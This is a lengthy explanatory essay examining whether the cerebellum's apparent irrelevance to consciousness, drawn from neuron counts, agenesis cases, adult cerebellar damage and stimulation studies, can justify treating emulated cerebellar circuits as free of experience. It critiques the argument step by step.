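# The cerebellum as evidence that large neural structures can lack consciousness

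## What the cerebellum is and what is argued from it

The cerebellum is a tightly folded structure at the back of the skull, underneath the cerebral hemispheres. It is best known for coordinating movement, and people with a damaged cerebellum walk unsteadily and slur their speech. It also contains most of the neurons in the human brain. Yet people who lose much of it, and the few who are born without one, describe a largely ordinary conscious life. Many neuroscientists conclude that consciousness depends on how neurons are connected rather than on how many there are. Whether they are right matters to researchers who hope to simulate brains on computers, because the answer might help them identify which simulated circuits could have experiences.

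### Where the neurons are

The usual neuron counts come from one laboratory technique and very few brains. Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues (2009), in *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells*, counted the cells in the brains of four men aged 50 to 71 who had died without neurological disease. Neuron density varies greatly across the brain, which makes it hard to count neurons in slices of tissue, so the team ground each region into an even suspension of cell nuclei. They counted the nuclei in small samples under a microscope and used an antibody to identify those that came from neurons. The antibody misses a few cell types, including the cerebellum's output cells, but these are too rare to alter the totals.

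| Region | Neurons | Share of neurons | Mass | Share of mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebellum | 69.0 billion | 80% | 154 g | 10% |
| Cerebral cortex, with its white matter | 16.3 billion | 19% | 1,233 g | 82% |
| Rest of the brain | 0.7 billion | under 1% | 118 g | 8% |

These add up to about 86 billion. Textbooks had long given 100 billion, but when Herculano-Houzel informally surveyed senior neuroscientists, none could cite an original source for that number (*The Human Brain in Numbers*, 2009).

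Researchers disagree about how reliable the estimate of 86 billion neurons is. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that four brains are too few to estimate an average precisely. The published mean and spread support only a range of about 73 to 99 billion for men, and a later count of five elderly women by the same method supports 61 to 73 billion. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defends the original figure and stresses how difficult research on post-mortem brains is. Estimates for individual regions also vary. BioNumbers' *Number of granule cells in cerebellum* lists 109 billion for granule cells alone, the cerebellum's most common cell type, from an older method applied to 19 men. Diedrichsen and McDougle (2026), in *How does the cerebellum contribute to cognitive functions?*, estimate 50 billion. For the cortex, the review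 *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages between 10.2 and 21 billion neurons.

None of this undermines the argument from the cerebellum, which depends only on the cerebellum having many more neurons than the cortex. Even the lowest of these cerebellar figures is more than twice the highest cortical average.

The imbalance is greater in some other species. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) found 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times the human total. Of these, 251 billion were in the cerebellum, leaving about 6 billion in the rest of the brain. Someone who used neuron counts as a rough guide to an animal's capacity for experience would rank the elephant far above humans if they counted the cerebellum, and well below humans if they didn't.

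### What it does

Damage to the adult cerebellum most visibly disrupts the smooth coordination of movement. Christof Koch, a neuroscientist at the Allen Institute in Seattle, lists piano playing, typing and rock climbing among the skills that involve the cerebellum (*What Is Consciousness?*, Scientific American, 2018). A large part of what it does is timing. In a standard experiment, an animal repeatedly hears a tone and shortly afterwards feels a puff of air on the eye. It learns to close the eye just before the puff arrives, and this learning depends on the cerebellum. Theorists worked out the basic mechanism around half a century ago. Cerebellar cells receive a signal when something goes wrong or a significant event occurs, and they adjust their connections until their activity anticipates that signal to within tens or hundreds of milliseconds.

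Controlling movement is probably less than half of what the human cerebellum does. Diedrichsen and McDougle review evidence that most of the cerebellum exchanges signals with parts of the cortex that have no direct role in motor control. In brain scans, different cerebellar regions become active during tasks that involve working memory, language or social understanding. Some patients with cerebellar damage also have cognitive problems, which are subtler than the motor ones but replicable.

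Nobody knows what the cerebellum adds in these cases. A popular idea is that it performs the same operation everywhere, smoothing thought as it smooths movement. Nobody has yet stated that idea precisely enough to test it properly, and Diedrichsen and McDougle think it may be more productive to study each loop between cortex and cerebellum separately.

A role in cognition does not by itself imply a role in experience. People grasp objects at the right angle and find the keys on a keyboard with little awareness of how they do it, so a brain structure could contribute a good deal to cognition and nothing to conscious experience.

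### How it became a standard example

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi did much to make this example prominent. *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004) introduces the first problem of consciousness by asking why the thalamocortical system generates consciousness and the cerebellum does not. The thalamocortical system consists of the cerebral cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that has two-way connections with the cortex. The comparison is useful because the cerebellum also has huge numbers of neurons and synapses, receives orderly inputs from the environment and controls outputs, so none of these features can explain the difference.

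*Qualia* (2009), a later mathematical paper on the same theory, opens with the same contrast. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, used it to urge caution about animals. A bee's brain is dense and complicated, but so is the cerebellum, and it is hard to know which of the two human structures the bee's circuits resemble when it comes to experience. Koch's 2018 essay presented the example to general readers. Berlucchi and Marzi (2019), in *Neuropsychology of Consciousness*, report that scientists generally give the cerebellum little or no role in consciousness, but the only work they cite for this is a review by Koch, Tononi and two colleagues. The consensus seems real, but many of the statements of it come from a small group of theorists.

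### Terms

A system is conscious, or has experiences, if there is something it is like to be that system. A person with a toothache, for example, feels it throb. Consciousness differs from wakefulness, since dreamers have experiences while asleep and some brain-damaged patients open their eyes each day with no sign of awareness. It also differs from intelligence and from the ability to report experiences. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is. A toothache has negative valence, while the sight of a grey wall has hardly any. On many ethical views, an experience matters for welfare because of its valence.

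A condition is necessary for something if that thing cannot happen without it, and sufficient if it is enough to bring that thing about. According to Berlucchi and Marzi, for example, any one of several arousal systems in the brain is sufficient to keep an animal awake, but only the one that uses the chemical messenger orexin is necessary, so an animal that loses one of the others stays awake.

A structure contributes to an experience if its activity is part of what makes up the experience, and merely influences it if it acts on the structures that do contribute. Light falling on the retina changes what a person sees, but Tononi (2005) notes that people whose retinas stop working in adulthood still have vivid visual images and dreams. The retina therefore appears to influence visual experience without contributing to it. The 2015 version of *Consciousness* extends the point to circuits that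 run from the cortex to deeper structures and back, which can alter an experience without contributing to it.

The remaining terms describe wiring. Suppose cell A excites cell B, and B excites cell C. If no path leads back from C, the chain is feedforward, and signals never return to cells they have already passed through. A connection from C back to A makes the circuit recurrent. If that connection is excitatory, activity can keep circulating after the input has ended. If it is inhibitory, C's firing quiets A and the activity dies down sooner. A module is a group of cells that interact strongly with one another and weakly with the rest. Tononi's 2004 paper illustrates the idea with a model network of 24 elements in three tightly connected groups of eight.

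### Emulating a part of a brain

Whole-brain emulation means building a computer model that reproduces a brain's components and their interactions at a chosen level of detail. It requires a map of the connections, recordings of living neurons, and enough computing power and memory to run the model. Neuroscientists have mapped the wiring of an entire adult fruit fly brain, which has fewer than a million neurons. A human brain has tens of billions, and recording neurons' activity is harder than tracing their connections.

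Emulating parts of a brain comes before emulating a whole one, because a small region costs less to map and researchers can check a model of it against recordings from the same tissue. The cerebellum looks like a good place to start, because its local circuit is fairly uniform across regions and the basic theory of how it learns has held up well. An emulated circuit is a model of one part of a brain, running on its own.

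Such a part raises a welfare question because nobody knows how much of a brain it takes to feel something. Tononi and Koch ask whether patients with massive brain damage could have a limited awareness, perhaps only of sound or of pain, in one or a few isolated areas of cortex that remain active. An emulated circuit would also be isolated. It could not complain, and its builders could run thousands of copies, so if its states were unpleasant, the harm could be large before anyone suspected it. A researcher deciding what to build would want a test that does not rely on reports, and could at least inspect the circuit's wiring.

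### The argument in five steps

The cerebellum appears to offer such a test. Spelled out in full, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. Losing or stimulating the cerebellum barely changes a person's experience.
2. So the cerebellum contributes little or nothing to that experience.
3. Features of its wiring explain why.
4. Those features also leave the cerebellum without any experience of its own.
5. A simulated circuit with the same features would lack experience too, and so is reasonably safe to build.

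Step 1 is an observation that most researchers broadly accept. Koch reports that cerebellar patients complain of clumsier typing or piano playing but never of losing any aspect of consciousness. The strength of this evidence depends on how carefully anyone has questioned them. Berlucchi and Marzi describe a study in which researchers prompted people with damage to the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, to describe their thoughts at intervals. The researchers found that these patients' spontaneous thoughts lacked the detailed visual scenes that healthy people reported. Berlucchi and Marzi knew of no similar study of cerebellar patients.

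Step 2 is an inference from that observation. It is also widely accepted, but it is less secure than it looks, because removing a structure tests only whether it is necessary. A structure might contribute to experience in an intact brain and still be dispensable. Patients who have a whole cerebral hemisphere removed, for example, remain conscious and keep a sense of self, yet nobody infers that the missing hemisphere had contributed nothing. A defender of step 2 can reply that the remaining hemisphere closely resembles the lost one and can carry on much of its work, whereas the brain has no second cerebellum. Small injuries towards the back of the cortex can also abolish a whole class of experience, such as colour or motion, and nothing comparable seems to follow from cerebellar injury. This reply makes step 2 probable, but it relies on more evidence than the fact that patients remain conscious.

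Step 3 moves the argument from evidence to explanation. Koch's version, in Scientific American, is that the cerebellum is almost entirely feedforward and consists of hundreds or more modules that barely interact. Many researchers find an explanation of this kind plausible, but the cortex and the cerebellum differ in many ways, and a single contrast cannot show which difference matters. *The Problem with Phi* (2015) raises this objection to Tononi's theory by constructing a deliberately arbitrary rival. If the rival also predicts an unconscious cerebellum, then the prediction gives little reason to prefer Tononi's theory.

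Step 4 is a much more doubtful extrapolation. The evidence so far concerns the experience of the person talking to the doctor. Some part of that person's brain might have a separate experience that the person cannot access. A patient could not report such an experience before losing the cerebellum and would not miss it afterwards, so the clinical findings would be the same whether or not it existed. Step 4 therefore depends on whether step 3 has identified features that every kind of experience requires. Even supporters of Tononi's theory leave the possibility of separate experience partly open. *Carving Nature at Its Joints* (2023), a critical comparison of theories, quotes Tononi and colleagues as allowing that loops of neurons in the cerebellum might form many tiny separate entities, which they dismiss as ontological "dust".

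Step 5 extrapolates again, from living tissue to a computer, and adds a practical judgement about risk. Tononi and Koch would accept that an emulated cerebellum feels next to nothing, but they think the same of any simulation on a digital computer, even a faithful one of the whole human brain. On their view, the simulated circuit's wiring is irrelevant to step 5, and an emulated cortex would be just as safe. The wiring matters to people who think a simulation could be conscious if it reproduced the right organisation, and they need a reason to believe that the cerebellum's organisation is the wrong kind.

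The doubts about each step also accumulate. For illustration, if someone is 95% sure of each of the first two steps and 80% sure of each of the other three, given the steps before it, the chance that the whole chain holds is about 46%. An emulated cerebellum might still lack experience for some other reason, but a builder who relied on this argument alone would have much less assurance than the clinical evidence it starts from seems to provide.

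## What people lose when the cerebellum is missing or damaged

The clinical evidence for step 1 comes from two groups of people. A few were born with no cerebellum, or almost none, a condition called cerebellar agenesis. Many more had a normal cerebellum until a stroke, tumour, infection or inherited disease damaged it.

### People born without one

In 2014, Yu and colleagues reported in *Brain* on a 24-year-old woman who had gone to a hospital in China with dizziness and nausea. Scans showed fluid where her cerebellum should have been. She had not spoken intelligibly until about six or walked unaided until seven. As an adult she still walked unsteadily and slurred her words a little, but she understood speech, expressed herself without trouble and was fully oriented. The doctors' routine checks of her coordination, gait, language and orientation could not reveal whether her experience differed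 from other people's.

More is known about the daily life of Jonathan Keleher, an American who was 33 when a reporter interviewed him for Michigan Public's *A Man's Incomplete Brain Reveals Cerebellum's Role In Thought And Emotion*. He sat up, walked and talked late, and a brain scan found the cause when he was five. After years of special education, speech therapy and physical therapy, he lives on his own and has an office job. He can't balance on a bicycle. Soon after getting his driving licence, he wrecked his father's car at a busy junction where he had too much to keep track of at once, and he no longer drives. His sister says he is a great listener but isn't introspective and doesn't have the deeper conversations that build close relationships, and Keleher agreed. His family also had to teach him how to behave in company and show emotion.

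Other people with agenesis range from largely independent to severely disabled. *Two Curious Cases of Complete Cerebellar Agenesis* (Leck and Pickett, 2021) describes a 55-year-old accountant and a 70-year-old retired mechanic, both with poor balance since childhood. Doctors diagnosed the accountant with cerebral palsy when she was two and discovered that she had no cerebellum only after she sought help for back pain. *Clinical and MRI findings of cerebellar agenesis in two living adult patients* (2016) describes a 61-year-old man with severe cognitive impairment and a 26-year-old woman whose impairment was mild. The 48-year-old man in *Learning to live without the cerebellum* (2015) had severe delays in movement, thinking and emotional development as a child and adolescent but improved over the years.

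Leck and Pickett's review brings the published total to roughly twenty cases, several of them infants. Many of these people have some cerebellar tissue left, so the number depends on how strictly one defines absence. The sample probably underrepresents both the most and the least affected people. *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria Associated with Rare Variants* attributes the shortage of behavioural data to high mortality, which suggests that many of the worst affected die before anyone can test them. People who cope well may never have a brain scan.

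### The dispute over H.C.

Neurologists have argued for decades about whether anyone can move normally without a cerebellum. Much of the argument concerns H.C., who died in London in 1939, aged 76. Nobody knew that he lacked a cerebellum until a dissection after he died. His brain went into the anatomy collection at Cambridge, where people came to say that he had moved normally. In one version of the story, he had carried bricks up onto roofs. The neuroscientist Mitchell Glickstein called this a myth in 1994. He argued that every well-documented case of cerebellar agenesis involved serious problems with movement, and that there was no evidence about how H.C. had moved.

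Boyd (2010), in *Cerebellar agenesis revisited*, replied with papers found in a family garage. Boyd's father, the anatomist who first described the brain, had kept H.C.'s medical history and death certificate. The certificate listed H.C. as a manual labourer. When H.C. entered hospital at 67, a neurologist found him slow and slurred in speech but able to look after himself and get around unassisted. He had also been diagnosed with dementia by then, so it is hard to tell which of his problems came from the missing cerebellum, and no record describes how he moved during his working life.

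Lemon and Edgley (2010), in *Life without a cerebellum*, find support for both sides. They write that H.C. evidently held a manual job, but that a neurologist might describe someone with considerable disability as "able to get around unassisted", and that the roof-climbing is not believable. They also discuss H.K., a woman of 59 whose agenesis was discovered when she suddenly lost her hearing. Unlike H.C., she could be tested while alive. She had talked late, never learned to read or write, and handled objects clumsily. She also failed to learn to blink in anticipation of a puff of air. Even so, she worked in an electronics workshop. Her case supports Glickstein on movement and Boyd on whether people with agenesis can work. Neither Glickstein nor Boyd doubted that such people are conscious.

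### What agenesis can and cannot show

Doctors have tested these people's movement, speech, memory and reasoning, but almost nobody has asked them systematically what their experience is like. In *When one is Enough*, one of the few perceptual studies, Ronconi, Casartelli and colleagues (2017) measured how quickly a person with agenesis responded to sights, sounds, and both together. This person responded faster to sounds than to sights, as healthy people do, but was clearly worse at combining the two senses. This is a perceptual deficit, but we cannot tell from reaction times whether the world looked or sounded any different to this person.

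Interviews would provide only limited evidence. Someone born without a cerebellum has no earlier experience to compare with the present, and Keleher, whose sister describes him as not introspective, may not reliably notice or report subtle differences. The absence of complaints is therefore weak evidence that nothing is different.

Compensation is a further difficulty. The neurologist Jeremy Schmahmann, who has studied Keleher, thinks Keleher trained other parts of his brain to do the cerebellum's work. Lemon and Edgley note that people with agenesis are much less impaired than adults whose cerebellum is suddenly damaged, and that the rest of their brain may work differently from other people's. If other tissue took over the cerebellum's role in movement, it could also have taken over any role the cerebellum has in experience. Agenesis therefore shows that a human brain can be conscious without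 ever having had a working cerebellum, but not whether the cerebellum contributes to consciousness in people who have one.

### Damage in adulthood

Adults whose cerebellum is damaged can compare life before and after, which makes them better witnesses. The best-known study of them, *The cerebellar cognitive affective syndrome* (Schmahmann and Sherman, 1998), examined 20 patients over seven years, excluding anyone with signs of other brain disease. Thirteen had had strokes, three had inflammation after an infection, three had a degenerative disease and one had had a tumour removed.

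Nearly all the patients had cognitive problems. Eighteen had trouble with executive functions such as planning, switching between tasks and holding information in mind. Nineteen struggled to draw or copy a diagram. Thirteen had difficulty naming things, and some spoke ungrammatically or in an odd, childish tone. Fifteen had changed in personality, becoming emotionally flat or saying and doing inappropriate things. Schmahmann and Sherman named this combination the cerebellar cognitive affective syndrome. It was worst after large or sudden injuries and after damage to the posterior lobe, the larger rear part of the cerebellum. Later research broadly supports these findings. In *The cognitive cerebellum*, Tenório, Vieira and colleagues (2026) review studies of inherited cerebellar diseases and find that cognitive problems are common but vary considerably between diseases, while vocabulary and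 comprehension are usually preserved.

Lemon and Edgley urge caution about such findings because the deficits tend to be mild, and a person who has to correct every movement deliberately has less attention to spare for a test. Schmahmann and Sherman had anticipated part of this objection. Their patients also did badly on untimed spoken tests, and one student who copied a complex figure drew smooth lines but couldn't organise them into the right shape. Clumsiness probably explains some, but not all, of the poor scores.

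All 20 patients were awake and could recount their medical history. Some also described changes in their experience. A 50-year-old communications director noticed on the day of her stroke that her thoughts came more slowly and took more effort. She was used to keeping several things in mind at once, but now she "had to let a bunch of things fall away". Eight days later she still had trouble following the classic novels she loved. A 20-year-old student with an inflamed cerebellum bumped into furniture because it was closer than she had judged.

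Koch's report that cerebellar patients never complain of losing any aspect of consciousness is hard to reconcile with these accounts, unless "aspect" means a whole category of experience, such as colour. The communications director still had conscious thoughts, but she noticed without prompting that there were changes in how fast they came, how many she could hold in mind at once and how much effort they took.

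Four patients had simultanagnosia, in which a person can pick out the items in a picture but can't grasp the scene as a whole. One of them, a college student, could identify the elements of a magazine advertisement but not what it showed. The picture may have looked fragmented to her, or she may have seen it normally but failed to work out what was going on. A bedside test cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Simultanagnosia usually follows damage to the parietal lobes, towards the back of the cortex, but cerebellar damage can produce something like it.

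The syndrome may arise in the cortex. Schmahmann and Sherman measured blood flow in three patients and found it reduced in parts of the cortex that scans showed to be undamaged. They could not tell how much of the syndrome came from the cerebellar injury itself and how much from the cortex losing its usual cerebellar input. If the change in the cortex altered these patients' experience, then the cerebellum influenced that experience without contributing to it, and step 2 still holds.

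When four patients repeated the tests one to nine months after falling ill, most of their average scores had moved towards the normal range, although executive function remained weak. Tissue destroyed by a stroke does not grow back, so it cannot have been indispensable to any ability that a stroke patient regains.

### Changes in feeling

Some of the most dramatic changes follow surgery for cerebellar tumours. The student who couldn't make sense of the advertisement had just had such a tumour removed. In the days after the operation she whined, undressed in the corridors, spoke in baby talk and hid under her sheets. Yet she was alert and knew her history, the day's events and her doctors' names. Her behaviour returned to normal over several months. Schmahmann and Sherman also cite a study of children who had similar operations. Eight of the 14 with damage to the vermis, the strip along the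 cerebellum's midline, had violent mood swings and unusual giddiness, which did not appear in children whose vermis was intact.

Coppola (2023), in *A review of the sufficient conditions for consciousness*, describes a 38-year-old who had hallucinations and uncontrollable emotional outbursts after surgery for a tumour in the same region. Hallucinations are changes in experience, so this looks like a counterexample to the idea that cerebellar damage does not affect experience. But it is only one case, and the patient had already changed markedly before the operation. A tumour there can also press on the brainstem, which helps keep the whole brain awake.

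Emotional behaviour is also an unreliable guide to what someone feels. *Emotional dysmetria after cerebellar-pontine stroke* (Long, DuVal and colleagues, 2023) describes a 63-year-old woman who wept uncontrollably after a stroke while knowing that her tears did not fit the situation. Her stroke had damaged part of the brainstem as well as the cerebellum. Researchers have to ask patients about their feelings to find out whether those feelings change, and they did so in two small studies.

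*Cerebellar damage impairs the self-rating of regret feeling in a gambling task* (Clausi, Coricelli and colleagues, 2015) compared 15 people with cerebellar damage and 15 healthy people. On each trial, participants bet virtual money on one of two wheels of fortune. Sometimes they saw only their own result, and sometimes also what the other wheel would have paid. They then rated how they felt, from −50 (extremely sad) to +50 (extremely happy). For healthy people, learning that the other wheel would have been better felt worse than an ordinary loss. The patients rated this regret as no worse than ordinary disappointment, and as significantly milder than the healthy group did (p = 0.027). The groups did not differ significantly in joy, relief or disappointment. The patients still tended to choose bets that would spare them regret, so regret still influenced their decisions in some way.

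The other study, *The cerebellum and emotional experience* (2007), compared six cerebellar stroke patients with nine healthy people. The patients reported less pleasure from images meant to make them happy, but found frightening images as unpleasant as the healthy people did, even though activity in several other brain regions differed between the groups.

These are among the few results that bear directly on reported experience, and they are not fully consistent. Joy was normal and one negative feeling, regret, was muted in the gambling task, while pleasure was muted and fear was normal with the images. The regret result would also not be statistically significant after a standard correction for comparing four emotions, which would require a p-value below 0.0125. Some patients in the gambling study had diseases, such as Friedreich's ataxia, that damage the nervous system well beyond the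 cerebellum. Cerebellar damage may well dull certain feelings, but nobody has established which ones.

### When expectations fail

Daniel, Vakil and Saban (2025) give a more precise account of what the cerebellum adds to thought in *High cognitive violation of expectations is compromised in cerebellar ataxia*. The cerebellum helps correct movements by comparing what was expected with what happened, and they tested whether it does something similar for arithmetic and language. Their patients had SCA6, an inherited disease whose damage is largely limited to the cerebellum. After exclusions, the three online experiments compared 15, 26 and 20 patients with equal numbers of healthy people of similar age and education.

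In the first experiment, participants saw 64 completed subtraction problems, half of them wrong, such as 9 − 5 − 1 = 4, and judged each one as quickly and accurately as they could. Healthy people took 238 milliseconds longer to judge wrong answers than right ones, and for patients this delay was 160 milliseconds longer. Problems with an extra step also slowed everyone down, but they slowed patients by only 79 milliseconds more than healthy people, a difference that was not statistically significant.

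In the second experiment, participants moved letters along the alphabet, so that with a rule of +1, "C M" becomes "D N". Patients were about a second and a half slower overall. A wrong answer slowed them by 372 milliseconds more than it slowed healthy people. Moving two letters instead of one slowed them by only 108 milliseconds more than it slowed healthy people, again not a significant difference. Accuracy was similar in both groups in both experiments.

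In the third experiment, participants typed 23 short letter strings four times each without knowing that the strings followed an invented grammar. They then judged whether new strings followed the same rules. Patients did worse when valid and invalid strings were fairly easy to tell apart, but the groups did equally badly when the difference was hard to spot, perhaps because the task had become too difficult for anyone.

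Daniel and colleagues conclude that the cerebellum helps people deal with violated expectations in thought as well as in movement. The letter task supports this best. In the subtraction task, the difference between 160 and 79 milliseconds is too small, with groups of 15, to show convincingly that patients had particular trouble with wrong answers. The researchers also couldn't say whether patients were slower to detect a mismatch or to deal with it once detected.

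The experimenters measured speed and accuracy but didn't ask participants whether a wrong answer surprised them less. A patient could feel the same surprise a few hundred milliseconds later, or feel it at the usual time but take longer to choose a response. So the results concern cognition and don't show whether the patients' experience differed.

### Comparison with the cortex

A small cortical injury can remove other things from experience besides colour and motion. Damage to the underside of the cortex, towards the back, can leave a person unable to recognise familiar faces, even though they still see eyes, noses and mouths. After a stroke in the right parietal lobe, people often ignore the left half of space and may leave the food on that side of the plate. Coppola describes 11 patients with strokes confined to the precuneus, an area on the inner surface of the hemisphere. Their symptoms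 included ignoring one side of space, failing to recognise themselves and feeling that a limb was fading away.

One patient in Schmahmann and Sherman's series, a lawyer, had a stroke that destroyed almost all of the right half of his cerebellum and a good part of the left. If the cells were spread evenly, he lost something like 30 billion neurons or more, roughly twice as many as the whole cortex contains. Two weeks later he was alert and oriented. He behaved inappropriately, struggled to sit up and couldn't reproduce a simple arrangement of objects, but he could see the objects and describe them. None of the 20 patients in the series ignored half of space.

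This contrast is the best clinical support for step 2, and it doesn't depend on compensation from birth. But while routine examinations readily detect the loss of half of space, they would miss a slight change in how things look or sound. *Consensus Paper: The Role of the Cerebellum in Perceptual Processes*, a joint review by specialists, says that the cerebellum considerably influences perception and that some perceptual deficits may currently go unnoticed. The evidence makes it unlikely that cerebellar damage removes a whole category of experience, but is much less informative about subtle changes.

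The frontal lobes complicate the argument. Coppola describes a child born with almost none of the frontal cortex. At eight, the child had trouble with attention and abstract thinking, but was evidently conscious, with relatively normal emotions, language and memory. In an older case, surgeons removed much of both frontal lobes from a man, and people who knew him still recognised his behaviour afterwards. Researchers disagree about whether the surgeons removed all of the prefrontal cortex, the part that matters most to this debate. Coppola explicitly compares missing frontal cortex with cerebellar agenesis, because in both conditions a person lacks a large part of the brain and still has experiences.

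The argument that the cerebellum contributes nothing to experience because people born without one are conscious would also imply that the frontal lobes contribute nothing. Some researchers would welcome that conclusion, since they already locate experience mainly towards the back of the cortex. But the frontal cortex has the dense two-way connections that the cerebellum is supposed to lack. If the frontal cortex contributes nothing, then such connections aren't enough, and step 3 needs a finer distinction.

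Other researchers think the frontal lobes do contribute to ordinary experience. They have to accept that a person can be conscious without a structure that normally contributes to experience, so agenesis no longer supports step 2 of the five-step argument. The reasoning is even harder to apply to children born without most of their cortex, some of whom show signs of awareness. Adults who lose cerebellar tissue but keep every major category of experience are better evidence for step 2.

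The cerebellum, then, is not necessary for consciousness, but losing it does have effects. The phrase "barely changes" in step 1 is fair only if it means that people remain conscious and lose no whole category of experience. It poorly describes what happened to the woman who could no longer follow her novels.

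## What stimulation and brain imaging show

Step 1 also implies that stimulating the cerebellum should change a person's experience as little as losing it does. Stimulation has an advantage over damage as evidence because researchers can turn it on and off. A person can therefore compare the two states directly, and the brain has little time to compensate.

### Electrodes on the cerebellum

The simplest test would be to apply current to the cerebellum of someone who is awake and ask what they notice. Surgeons often do this with the cortex, to avoid cutting tissue that a patient needs for speech or movement. They have directly stimulated the human cerebellum much less often, and mostly to look for movements. In *Mapping motor representations in the human cerebellum* (2013), a team stimulated the rear of the cerebellum in 20 patients during operations on tumours elsewhere in the brain. Two-second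 bursts of current moved single joints on the same side of the body. Stimulating some sites moved the head, and stimulating others moved the face, arm or leg. In a sizeable region in between, stimulation mostly had no effect. The timing of the movements suggested that the signals had travelled through the brainstem and not the cortex.

Ashida, Walsh and colleagues (2022), in *Sensory and motor electrophysiological mapping of the cerebellum in humans*, used similar stimulation in five patients under general anaesthesia and got no muscle response. They note that only 8% of the sites in the earlier study had produced one. Neither team was studying what patients felt, and Ashida's patients were unconscious, so they could not have reported it. These operations therefore provide very little evidence for or against a cerebellar role in experience.

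People with implanted cerebellar stimulators could say how they felt. Ponce, Klaus and Schutter (2021), in *A Brief History of Cerebellar Neurostimulation*, trace the practice to the American neurosurgeon Irving Cooper, who began placing electrodes on the cerebellum in the early 1970s to treat epilepsy and cerebral palsy. Purkinje cells, which carry the output of the cerebellar cortex, inhibit the cells they connect to, and Cooper hoped that stimulating them would calm an overactive brain. His early results looked good, with seizure activity falling by half in 18 of his first 32 patients, according to *Stimulation and Neuromodulation in the Treatment of Epilepsy*. Several double-blind trials then failed to reproduce the benefit, but the treatment still spread widely. A second *Consensus Paper*, on cerebellar stimulation (2019), mentions about 600 patients with cerebral palsy at 18 clinics.

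Some of these patients reported changes in how they felt. *The cerebellum and anxiety* cites a study of people with neurological illness in which long-term stimulation reduced "tension-anxiety" in 63% and improved mood in 38%, while 8% became more tense. Since Cooper's results for seizures and spasticity shrank in blinded trials, expectation may account for much of the change in mood too. Some patients may also have felt less tense because their spasms eased.

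Psychiatrists also tried the implants. The neurosurgeon Robert Heath believed that the cerebellum was connected to the brain's emotional circuits, and surgeons fitted people with schizophrenia with a pacemaker in the chest, wired to electrodes on the cerebellum. *Cerebellar stimulation in schizophrenia* reports that some patients improved, many refused to wear the equipment, and some long-term users developed headaches and vertigo.

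Electrical current in the cerebellum can probably alter a person's mood and comfort, but these effects are very different from the flashes of light that current in the visual cortex produces. However, Cooper and Heath were trying to treat disease, and a patient who noticed something faint and hard to describe might never have mentioned it.

### Magnetic pulses through the skull

Most of the recent work uses transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), in which a coil held against the head creates a brief magnetic pulse that induces current in the tissue beneath. *The cerebellum and anxiety* describes two small studies of healthy volunteers. Fast pulses over the middle of the cerebellum raised positive mood, and slow pulses amplified negative mood. The researchers acknowledged that their measure of mood in the first study was not objective.

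Coppola cites a meta-analysis of 44 studies as showing that cerebellar TMS has a medium-sized effect on the accuracy of perception. The figures match those in *Probing cerebellar involvement in cognition through a meta-analysis of TMS evidence* (Gatti, Rinaldi and colleagues, 2021), but that analysis was about cognition in general. It covered 41 studies, which contained 44 experiments that measured accuracy. Nine of these experiments tested social cognition, seven working memory, six executive functions and six the judgement of time. Most of the others tested further kinds of memory or spatial cognition. Many of the tasks involve perceiving something, but perception was not one of the categories.

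Gatti and colleagues emphasise an effect size of d = 0.61 (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.73), which means that accuracy with stimulation differed from accuracy without it by about 0.6 standard deviations on average. They ignored the direction of each effect because TMS can improve performance as well as impair it, but this inflates the average. If two experiments find effects of +0.2 and −0.2 by chance, the average is zero with the signs included and 0.2 without them.

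Gatti and colleagues also ran the analysis keeping the sign of each effect, which shows whether performance improved or worsened. They left out experiments in which "better" and "worse" had no clear meaning. Accuracy fell by 0.45 standard deviations on average (0.27 to 0.62), while response times did not change reliably. Their test indicated publication bias in the unsigned accuracy figure but not in the signed one, so 0.45 is the better number to quote. The effect is still real, and it is good evidence that stimulating the cerebellum affects the mind.

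Some of that effect may come from outside the cerebellum. *Disruption of State Estimation in the Human Lateral Cerebellum* warns that a coil in this position can also stimulate the neck muscles and the nerves to the arm, and that its noise can startle people. Experimenters usually control for this by applying pulses elsewhere on the head or using a dummy coil, which helps but doesn't reproduce every twitch. The bigger problem is that accuracy, like the reaction times of cerebellar patients, doesn't directly measure experience. A volunteer may see which way some dots are moving as clearly as ever and still choose the wrong button. Ratings of how clear or vivid the motion looked would be more direct evidence of what the volunteer experienced.

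### Stimulating the rest of the brain

Stimulation elsewhere can have much stronger effects. Coppola describes a patient who reported that "the system I know as 'myself' leaves my body" when surgeons stimulated the midline towards the back of the cortex. Another stopped responding while the fibres between the thalamus and that region were stimulated, and afterwards reported having been in a dream. In *Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness*, awake surgical patients reported on a hand movement as they performed it. Stimulating either of two cortical areas stopped the hand, but when the stimulation was in the premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements, patients did not realise they had stopped.

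Stimulating deeper structures produces the strongest reactions. Coppola's cases include severe depression from stimulating the substantia nigra in the midbrain, intense pleasure from the nucleus accumbens and complex negative emotions from the hypothalamus. Stimulating the thalamus has partly woken anaesthetised monkeys.

The contrast between these examples and the apparently inert cerebellum is less fair than it looks. Researchers have far more data on the rest of the brain. *A probabilistic map of motor and cognitive functions*, for example, pools 4,325 stimulation sites. Stimulating large parts of the cortex also rarely changes experience. Coppola cites a review of 1,537 stimulations in 67 patients, in which current readily changed experience in areas devoted to a single sense but rarely did so in the prefrontal cortex or along the rear midline. Many researchers who dismiss the cerebellum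 locate experience towards the back of the cortex, which includes some of these less responsive areas. They therefore can't treat a lack of response to stimulation as proof that a region contributes nothing to experience.

The second half of step 1 therefore holds in roughly the same limited sense as the first. Nobody has shown that stimulating the cerebellum reliably creates or removes a whole category of experience. Stimulation does appear to affect mood and performance, and almost nobody has looked carefully for subtler changes.

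### Does cerebellar activity track consciousness?

Coppola cites about ten brain-imaging studies in which cerebellar activity or connectivity differed between conscious and unconscious people. One might expect no such difference if the cerebellum had nothing to do with consciousness. Coppola complains that researchers tend to mention the result in passing or report it only in the supplementary materials.

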